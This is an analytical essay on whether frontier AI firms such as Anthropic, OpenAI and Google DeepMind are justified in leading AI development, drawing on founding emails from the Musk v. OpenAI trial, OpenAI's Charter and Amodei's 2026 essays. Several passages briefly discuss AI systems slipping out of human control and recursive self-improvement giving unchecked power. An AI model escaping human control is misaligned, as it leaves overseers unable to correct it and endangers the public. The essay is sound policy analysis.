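# Why AI firms say they should lead frontier AI development, and whether the claim holds

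## What the firms claim and what would have to be true

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies do this work. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded to build Grok. Leaders at several of them have warned that the technology could do catastrophic harm, and they continue to build it. One reason they give, the leadership claim, is that the world is better off if their own firm is among those at the frontier.

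Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave a full version of the claim in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that a company that built AI carefully could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, make a different case in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they present competition between companies as a protection against any one of them gaining too much power. Why people at these firms believe these claims is a separate question from whether the claims are true.

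Much of the talk is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Firms define it differently. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* gives OpenAI's definition as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it spoke of the start of an "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Whether that era has started depends a good deal on whose definition one uses.

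### Who is at the front, and what it costs to be there

A frontier model is a neural network with an enormous number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer's computers feed the network a vast body of text, have it repeatedly predict what comes next, and shift the parameters slightly after each error. Later stages train the model on tasks where its attempts can be scored, such as writing code that has to run. The arithmetic for all these stages occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Bigger networks and more data have so far tended to give better models, so each generation has cost more to train.

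Using the finished model also takes computing power, and using more of it produces better answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, ran Claude Opus 5.5 at different effort settings, which control how long the model works on a problem. The model scored 35 at the lowest setting and 58 at the highest, which cost ten times as much per task.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27 per cent of it on serving paid use, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). The other $6.5 billion or so went to training, research, free users and other uses. The same article cites a report that OpenAI may burn $45 billion in cash this year, and puts AI-related borrowing in 2026 at more than $500 billion. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record,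 according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Very high fixed costs are the usual cause of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. They also reduce contestability, the ease with which a newcomer or follower can challenge the leaders. But the leaders are currently close together. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is first with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second with 62 in the 17 November ranking, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60. Neither Meta nor xAI had a model in the top six in October, though Meta's Muse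 Wonder Full led one of the nine tests. SpaceXSI, the company now behind Grok, was testing Grok 4.8 with some users in November, according to HeadTopics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*.

The November flagships from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all closed, meaning the developer keeps the parameters and sells access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run or alter it. In October the best model in this category, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 12 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best model whose weights were already public was 26 points behind. The previous version of the index had shown a gap of just 3 points, so some of the apparent widening may come from the change of tests.

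### Four meanings of "leadership"

The plainest meaning of "leading" is having the best model, but this is also the shortest-lived kind of lead. Claude Opus 5.5 led the index on 27 October and was fourth three weeks later. In between, Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* noted that the lead had changed again. Even the current order depends on the settings. The newsletter writer thezvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the top models tie at 62 when Fable 5.2 is set one notch below its maximum effort. A brief lead can still be worth a lot of money. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a study of its own business customers, found that weekly requests to frontier models per active user rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold.

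Leadership can also mean holding the most computing power, which produces a different list of leaders. Nvidia is a major supplier of AI chips. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Google, which designs its own chips, had nearly 100 outside customers for them in November. Microsoft plans to expand its own Maia line of chips from 2027. A company that supplies computing power can earn money from several competing developers at once and has some influence over who can compete. Rivals may match a benchmark score within weeks, but they need years to match data centres and chip designs.

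When people at Anthropic talk about leading, they often mean setting norms and rules. Amodei calls the norm-setting a "race to the top", in which a firm leads rivals to copy safer practices by showing that these can succeed commercially. He also wants a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block a model. OpenAI would have the laboratories agree on capability limits among themselves, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, which compares the two proposals. A firm that helps write its own rules invites suspicion of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Critics of Amodei's September essay raised a similar worry, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

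The remaining meaning is custody of a system that could give its holder lasting power. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If that loop ran fast enough, a lead of a few months might grow instead of closing, and whoever controlled the system might gain economic, military or political control that others could no longer check. This outcome is usually called concentration of power. In September, Altman named it and loss of human control as the two ways AI could go very badly, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Amodei has said he is at least somewhat uncomfortable with how much power is already concentrating in the industry, "almost by accident" (quoted in Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

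Arguments about the leadership claim often shift from one of these meanings to another. For example, if rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, that counts in favour of Anthropic as a setter of norms, but it is no reason to trust Anthropic, or anyone else, with custody of a self-improving system.

### The claim as six premises

Spelled out, the claim comes to this:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whoever builds it.
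2. Who builds it changes how things turn out.
3. This firm is more careful, or better motivated, than the firm that would otherwise take its place.
4. A firm has to be at the frontier to have influence.
5. The firm's entry does not speed up the race by enough to cancel the good it does.
6. The power the firm gains will stay accountable.

Premises 1 to 3 make up the counterfactual argument that, since someone will build powerful AI anyway, it is better for a more careful developer to build it. The remaining premises concern the downsides of acting on that argument.

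**Whether powerful AI is coming anyway** depends partly on how close the competitors are. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, one firm dropping out alone would delay powerful AI by months at most. But we can't infer from those figures what would happen if several firms stopped together under a treaty or a law. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters in September that America cannot pause because China won't, which is a prediction about policy from someone who helps make it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei said in January that China was several years behind in its ability to make frontier chips in quantity, so his own view of China is more mixed than "coming anyway" suggests. The premise is therefore safest in a narrow form, that no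 single firm can prevent powerful AI by abstaining. To show that nobody can prevent or much delay it would take evidence about governments and chip supply, which model rankings don't provide.

The premise that Amodei defends at greatest length is that **it matters who builds AI**. He argues that the risks are not fixed but depend on what the developer does. Whether a criminal can use a model to design a weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installed and tested. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how the developer trained it, how well anyone can see what it is doing inside, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. The argument is persuasive for misuse, where the developer can choose among known precautions, but weaker for loss of control, where the known precautions may not be enough. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September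 that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that his company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. If nobody knows how to build such a system safely, a careful developer could fail as badly as a careless one. Evidence that particular safety methods work, and that some firms use them and others do not, would help to settle whether the builder matters.

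**Whether this firm is better than its replacement** depends on who would replace it. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its staff, customers and chips would probably go mostly to OpenAI, Google and other established companies, so it should be compared with them rather than, as people tend to do, with the most reckless developer imaginable. Two rivals can both pass this test, but only if each is better than whoever would replace it. The best evidence is what a firm does when caution puts it at a disadvantage. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Outsiders can't easily judge how much such delays hurt a firm. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day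 it announced its delay, and Világgazdaság observes that slower development may help the company's profitability. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, thought neither company was acting responsibly.

The claim that **influence requires a place at the frontier** is too strong if taken strictly. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. In his main example, he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is his own account, and he doesn't say how often this has happened, but one could check it by finding out when each firm adopted each practice. It also matters what outsiders can achieve without a model of their own. METR, a non-profit that evaluates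 AI systems, recently reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, though at Anthropic's invitation.

**The firm may speed up the race**, a cost that Amodei concedes in part. He writes that being ahead gives a company more influence over the others but "also accelerates the field". One more strong competitor adds to race dynamics, the pressure on developers to move faster, or spend less on safety, than each would choose alone. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the premise is about the whole field's pace, not just Anthropic's. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta launched twelve major models in six weeks this autumn, by the count in Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). That is consistent with a race but doesn't show which firms are causing others to speed up. A better test would be whether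 rivals bring forward launches or raise spending after one firm moves.

A firm may have been wrong to join the race and still be right to stay in it, because leaving would not undo the acceleration its arrival caused. Amodei now argues for pacing, which means slowing gains in capability, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. Pacing is an attempt to keep a leading firm's influence while adding less to the acceleration.

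**Whether the power stays accountable** depends on who can overrule the people in charge. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns, but have a lot of room to decide how much weight to give that purpose. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to a developer's systems and safety practices. They can find problems, but it is unclear whether they can stop anything. OpenAI relies more on competition, and wants an industry in which "many companies can succeed", as quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Competitors may well restrain one another while their capabilities are similar, but it is much less clear that they could do so once one of them was far ahead, which is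 the case people worry about. Evidence of accountability would come from charters, shareholdings and laws, and from whether anyone has ever used them to make a leading firm act against its wishes.

All six premises have to hold, at least roughly, so the whole argument can be doubtful even when each premise is likely. Someone who gave every premise an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the set about 26 per cent (0.8 to the sixth power). The actual probability is harder to calculate because the premises are not independent (a careful firm is also more likely to accept oversight) and several are matters of degree. If being at the frontier makes influence easier but is not essential to it, the benefit is smaller but does not vanish. The overall test, in Amodei's own formulation, is whether total risk is lower with the firm than without it, and the answer could differ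 between companies.

### Sincerity, self-interest and truth

Whether the claim is true does not depend on whether the people making it are sincere. Hubinger says that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and he puts the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. There is no particular reason to doubt his sincerity. But the claim's premises are about rivals, governments and machines, and an honest person can be wrong about all of them, especially through motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing.

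It is also a mistake to treat a belief as false because the believer profits from it. A drug company profits if its drug works, and the drug may still work, but the company's self-interest makes its word less reliable, which is why regulators ask for trials. Amodei denies that Anthropic's warnings serve it commercially, and says that calling one's own models dangerous is not an effective marketing strategy. That may be true of warnings about AI in general, but the claim that Anthropic should be among the firms building it plainly does suit Anthropic. He and his six co-founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The pledge is some evidence about motive, so it bears on premise 3, which includes the claim of being better motivated. It has no bearing on whether China would pause or whether Anthropic's models make OpenAI hurry.

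## Founding documents and court records

Many of the people who make the leadership claim today own shares whose value depends on it. Their letters and contracts from the 2010s are worth reading because they made much the same argument then, when far less money was involved and OpenAI was a non-profit. Many of the letters are public only because Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its original mission. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026 and that the jury found for OpenAI.

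### DeepMind's search for independence

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a 34-year-old Londoner, told a conference in San Francisco that he was going to talk about building AGI. According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, he paused before saying "AGI", as if he had just realized what he was admitting. He founded DeepMind that year with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. According to *Book review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, Hassabis was motivated by a wish to surpass Newton and Einstein at understanding reality and by his identification with Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science-fiction novel who commands humanity's fleet against another species. Identifying with Ender is already close to the claim that AI firms should lead, since it puts one gifted person in a position to decide the future.

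In the year before Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. DeepMind's founders had asked for the agreement during the sale negotiations, although it brought them no income. 9to5Google, relaying Hodson's reporting, says that an ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Much of this account rests on one unnamed person familiar with the deal. DeepMind would not say who sat on the board, but all three founders were rumoured to be members. If they were, the agreement kept Google from controlling AGI partly by giving that control to DeepMind's founders.

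The founders then spent years seeking a firmer legal separation. Singh (2021) reports in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that their ideas included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind that non-profit groups use. Google sent one proposal back covered in red lines. In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Singh adds that an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Neither company has published the original agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it still binds Google. DeepMind had little to bargain with because it ran on Google's money and computers, and about the only threat it could make was that its researchers might leave.

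Hassabis concluded that governance structures don't make AI safe, because independent boards pursue their own agendas and charters set limits in the wrong places. He thought he could do more by earning trust inside Google and taking part in its decisions, and he described this as moving from idealist to realist. That is a reasonable lesson to draw from his experience, but this kind of influence can be lost when the person who has it changes jobs. Hassabis stepped aside as Google DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 for a role closer to the science, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, another DeepMind leader, said that the mission had not changed and that the unit had to operate with "absolute intention and velocity". *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary, is harsher. It describes a Google agreement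 that lets the US Department of War use its models for nearly anything, including autonomous weapons, and says that Hassabis sold DeepMind on condition that something like this would not happen.

### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who was running the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. Since it was going to happen, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would get start-up-style pay if it worked. The project would also support regulation "aggressively". Musk replied "Probably worth a conversation", according to the copy from the court file in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

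Altman makes nearly the whole counterfactual argument in these three sentences. He gives no reason for thinking that AI can't be stopped or that Google would be a bad owner. He may not have needed to, because Musk, a possible funder, probably distrusted Google already. Musk has since said that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder and once his close friend, did not take AI safety seriously enough. The email is therefore at least as good a guide to what Altman expected would persuade Musk as to what Altman himself believed.

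A month later, on 24 June, Altman said the mission was to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future that seemed safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

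So the plan for spreading power widely initially left the hard cases to five men from the technology business. Altman included some checks. The researchers' pay would not depend on what they built, and whoever ran the team probably wouldn't sit on the governing board. By November, the plan was for a board of Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google. These three would elect two outsiders, and the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Neither email describes how anyone outside could object to the board's decisions or remove its members. Altman also had a letter about regulation ready in June, but he advised holding it back until the new laboratory was under way.

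OpenAI opened in December 2015, and its founders used the moral argument to recruit. Co-founder Greg Brockman wanted to present the laboratory as a neutral group that cared about humanity winning, whichever company was ahead, and he told Musk that this was also the best way to become a leading research institution. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make the new staff large counter-offers, he told Musk that everyone felt great and was saying DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Musk had wanted to announce a $1 billion funding commitment to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and had promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. He donated $38 million, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*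 (2026).

Musk's fear of DeepMind seems to have been real. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* highlights a February 2016 message in which he wrote, "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress." He thought it would be bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Nobody in the published emails cites anything DeepMind had done to earn this description. DeepMind's founders had signed an agreement meant to keep AGI out of Google's sole control, so they and OpenAI's founders shared a worry about Google. Nobody in the published emails discusses helping DeepMind enforce that agreement instead of competing with it.

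### Computing power and the fight for control

OpenAI's founders began as donors and researchers, but within two years the cost of computing had led them to negotiate over shares. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that extra machines had once let a laboratory run more experiments but not bigger ones, so academic groups could still compete with Google. He said researchers could now combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment, which had increased the size of the smallest competitive cluster by a factor of 10 to 100. Each experiment in OpenAI's project to train a program to play the video game Dota 2 used more than a thousand processor cores.

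In his July email, which OpenAI (2024) published in response to Musk's lawsuit, he asked to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, at a capital cost of up to $12 million. He had "reason to believe" that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware in total. (Anthropic spent nearly that much on computing in the first half of 2026 alone.) He listed an "overwhelming hardware advantage" among the things OpenAI needed to build safe AGI. He wrote that the funding would give OpenAI a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born", which is a much more ambitious goal than making sure someone other than Google gets there first.

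Musk gave another reason for changing course when he forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. Brockman agreed and set out a path: a research non-profit until the end of 2017, a for-profit for research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at a date he marked with two question marks. In August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota, and Musk called the win the "triggering event" for the next step.

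They then had to agree on who would control the for-profit. Messages between Brockman and Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's who acted as go-between, describe Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 per cent. Musk took a milder position in his own email of 13 September. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or 16 members, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence. He thought that he and his allies "should probably lose" if everyone else they had chosen was truly against them.

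Sutskever and Brockman didn't believe Musk's control would be temporary. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want this, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They therefore expected him to keep control once AGI was close, whatever he intended at the time. They said they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator.

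They credited Altman with standing his ground against Musk, but they couldn't fully trust his judgement because "we don't understand your cost function", meaning what he was trying to achieve. They did not see why he cared so much about the title of chief executive, and said his stated reasons had changed. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they asked. "How does it connect to your political goals?"

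The two men also criticized themselves in the letter. They wrote that they had not seriously considered what success would mean for the world, because doing so "seemed so hubristic", and that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They hadn't pressed Musk about control because they thought their own equity was good enough. OpenAI had no shares at that point, but the expectation of some had still led two of its founders to overlook the danger they said OpenAI existed to prevent. They deserve credit for catching the mistake themselves, but it means that the early date of these documents doesn't make them free of self-interest.

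Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. A day later, Zilis reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and had found their messages "childish at times".

Brockman described the same dispute to the jury in May 2026. He testified that he and Sutskever would have accepted Musk as chief executive with a majority stake, but not with "unilateral total control over the AGI" (*OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company’s For-Profit Pivot*). He recalled Musk saying that "people needed to know he was in charge" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). Both statements closely match the letter, which Brockman wrote years before the lawsuit. He also testified that Musk stormed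 out of a meeting and that "I actually thought he was going to hit me" (TechCentral.ie, *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial*, 2026). The letter doesn't mention this, so it depends more on Brockman's word, and he had a lot to lose because he held a stake reported at $30 billion (Gulf News, *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake*, 2026). Sutskever gave his account some support, testifying that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me" (Fortune, 2026). Musk testified that he began to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman during the 2017 talks (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

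### How far to trust the exhibits

Emails from a lawsuit are good evidence of what someone wrote, to whom and when. These emails establish that people inside OpenAI were discussing the fear of one person controlling AGI in 2017, so it was not invented for the trial. They are much weaker evidence of how often the subject came up, or of what people decided by phone. For example, OpenAI says Musk explained on a call that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, but it offers no document to support this.

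The parties also chose what to publish. OpenAI arranged its selection under headings that argue its case, and black bars cover some passages, including the one right after Brockman's plan for a for-profit. Its copy of the September letter differs slightly from the court's. The court's version has the two men considering a final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement" (a promise not to recruit one another's staff), while OpenAI's has "even the non-solicit agreement". OpenAI's copy also puts all three replies at 2:17 p.m., although Altman's came the next day. These discrepancies don't change the argument, but the court's version of the letters is the better one to quote.

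Lawyers simplify the documents further. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's counsel told the jury that "all the documents corroborate" Altman. The September letter supports Altman about Musk and control, but in the same letter his co-founders doubt his motives. OpenAI probably looks more quarrelsome than its rivals partly because a court made so much of its founders' mail public. Most of what we know about DeepMind's negotiations comes from unnamed sources and from interviews that Hassabis chose to give.

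### The Charter and the capped profit

In January 2018 Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He thought it should attach itself to Tesla, his car company, which could pay for the computing. The others refused, and he left the board in February. Brockman had replied with a different plan. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," he wrote, and to keep it OpenAI should try its best to stay a non-profit, work harder on safety and refuse to race to the finish at the world's expense. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he added. He also thought OpenAI was the only organisation on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. If true, this would have been a very strong argument for premise 3, that this firm is better than its replacement. But eight years later, according to OpenAI's own chief scientist,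 no laboratory had solved the problem well enough.

OpenAI's Charter, published that April, turned these ideas into commitments. It says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This is premise 4, that influence requires being at the frontier, and the Charter asserts it without much argument. One case for it is that people who build the most capable systems see new problems first, and governments are more likely to consult them. But the clause sets no limit on cost. If OpenAI can only do good at the cutting edge, and staying there costs billions, then raising billions becomes part of the mission.

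But the Charter also says OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. The details would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

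The promise was unusual, and keeping it would have required a sacrifice. But OpenAI would decide whether the condition had been met, and it would have to judge both a rival's odds of success and its values. The odds are hard to estimate, and the values would be even harder to judge because the founders had started OpenAI out of distrust for the rival most likely to qualify. In 2018 that was DeepMind, which Musk, Sutskever and Brockman had all described months earlier as a possible source of dictatorship. People who believe they are needed because their rivals can't be trusted are unlikely to certify one of those rivals as value-aligned.

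In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control, saying it needed many billions of dollars and had been unable to raise that much as a charity. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would own everything above that. A year earlier Altman had been discussing a cap of 50 times. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests conflicted with the mission. In the announcement, OpenAI also repeated the Charter's offer in another form, saying it would merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors got nothing.

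These restraints were real, but they worked only while OpenAI's leaders kept them in place. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise to assist a rival and the cap on returns as reasons to trust its incentives. OpenAI has since restructured, and its April 2026 principles no longer include the promise to assist a rival, according to Euronews (2026). *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares each year's version of the official statement and finds that it lost its reference to safety in 2024.

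### Anthropic, and whether the distrust was justified

Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research when he left at the end of 2020. He founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and a group of OpenAI colleagues. The published OpenAI emails skip from March 2019 to October 2022, so there is no collection of private letters to explain the split. Amodei has said publicly that he preferred to pursue his own vision with people he trusted rather than argue with someone else about theirs. Judging by what they did, the founders still held the Charter's view that one has to build frontier models to influence how AI turns out, but no longer believed that OpenAI was the right place to do it.

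By then, AI founders had used this argument several times. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they distrusted Google and DeepMind. Sutskever and Brockman used Musk's fear of Hassabis against Musk. Amodei's group left OpenAI to build the same technology under different leaders, and in 2023 Musk started xAI to compete with OpenAI. DeepMind fits the pattern less well, since there was hardly another AGI laboratory to distrust in 2010, but its founders soon distrusted Google, its buyer. The letters give some support to the view that the founders wanted to run things themselves and found a noble reason for it. Both Musk and Altman wanted to be chief executive, and neither could explain why in a way that satisfied their colleagues.

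But the founders may have been right about one another. Google refused to give DeepMind its independence, Musk asked for control in writing, and OpenAI gave up the promise that made it different. On this evidence, each new group had good grounds for leaving or for refusing to join.

Even so, showing that the old firm has let people down is only half of premise 3. The new firm also has to behave better once it needs the same chips and investors, and the record on that is poor. DeepMind's agreement with Google had not secured its independence after seven years, and OpenAI stayed purely non-profit for a little over three. In both cases, people who sincerely wanted to restrain themselves came to depend on whoever could pay for the computers. These are only two cases, and Anthropic's founders had the advantage of watching one of them from inside, but they still have to show that they have done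 something to make their own case turn out differently.

A newcomer also changes how the older firms behave. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to speed up its work in response to ChatGPT. The merger ended DeepMind's long campaign for autonomy. Altman had proposed OpenAI so that Google would not be first, but OpenAI gave Google a reason to hurry and to keep DeepMind closer. A defender of OpenAI can fairly answer that without it, Google might have built up a long lead that nobody could check. We can't tell from the letters which would have been worse.

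If the distrust was justified each time, it is hard to see why the newest firm should be exempt. According to Fortune, Altman said at the 2026 trial that no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". Sutskever and Brockman reasoned the same way in their 2017 letter to Musk. They wanted "some other structure that avoids this possibility" of a dictator, rather than a better candidate for the role, but their letter doesn't describe that structure.

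## The public arguments for leading, and the replies

In private, the founders of these firms mostly assumed that AI was coming and argued about who should control it, but in public they have had to explain why a company that fears AI should build it. Anthropic has published the fullest explanation, in a 2023 statement of strategy and in several essays that its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in 2026. Anthropic and Amodei give five main reasons, some of which support a much weaker conclusion than the claim that these firms should lead.

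### Someone will build it anyway

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) treats rapid progress as something to prepare for rather than decide on. The computing used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and several of Anthropic's founders had helped to show that models improve predictably with size and more training data. The company guessed that computing for the largest models would grow another thousandfold in five years, and it put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade above 10 per cent. It wrote that it might have preferred a transition lasting centuries, but "we have to prepare for the outcomes we anticipate". Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) says that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

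A single company needs only the narrow form of premise 1 to justify building. If it left, AI development would slow very little, and the field would lose whatever safety the company would have added.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, replies that the people who call AI inevitable help make it so. Firms tell investors that AGI is close, and investors pay for the data centres that produce the next advance. Governments hear that if one company doesn't build AGI another will, which gives them an excuse to do nothing. The institute compares this with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on AI, partly out of fear of Japan, and failed even by its own standards. The comparison is weaker now, because today's systems work far better than anything the initiative produced. But the institute's main point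 doesn't depend on whether AGI is near. The tenfold yearly growth in computing came from companies' decisions to spend, and Anthropic is now one of the biggest spenders.

Amodei accepts this kind of reasoning in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he calls the belief that AI will inevitably end in doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". One could say much the same about the belief that someone will inevitably build powerful AI. His best defence is that a single believer may be unable to stop a self-fulfilling prophecy. If Anthropic stopped predicting powerful AI tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and their investors would carry on. This defence works for one firm acting alone, but not for the leading firms together, since they do most of the predicting and building.

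Some critics want a leading firm to close and to announce that it is doing so because nobody knows how to make the technology safe. Governments might take this warning more seriously than an essay, because the company would have given up such a large business to make it. Rivals that say they would slow down if the others did would also lose part of their excuse for continuing. Supporters admit that one closure probably wouldn't produce good laws or a treaty, but they think it has a better chance of doing so than the present strategy.

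Defenders reply that a company that closes does no more safety research, loses its staff and chips to rivals, and can send this signal only once. The public might also decide that the business had been failing anyway. These are reasons not to close early or without strong evidence, but they don't show that a closure would have no effect, and the less drastic signals firms have sent so far aren't enough to determine whether it would. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

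Anthropic's strategy leaves room for stopping. In 2023 Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable and the company's job would be to "sound the alarm" and help the world's institutions prevent dangerous AI. It said it should act as if this scenario might be true until it had enough evidence otherwise. Amodei repeated in November 2026 that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei explains neither why he thinks safe AI is possible nor why he expects to notice if it isn't. It would help a great deal to know what result would make Anthropic stop. Without such a condition, a firm can use the counterfactual argument to continue whatever it learns, because there will always be someone else who might build the AI.

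### The race to the top

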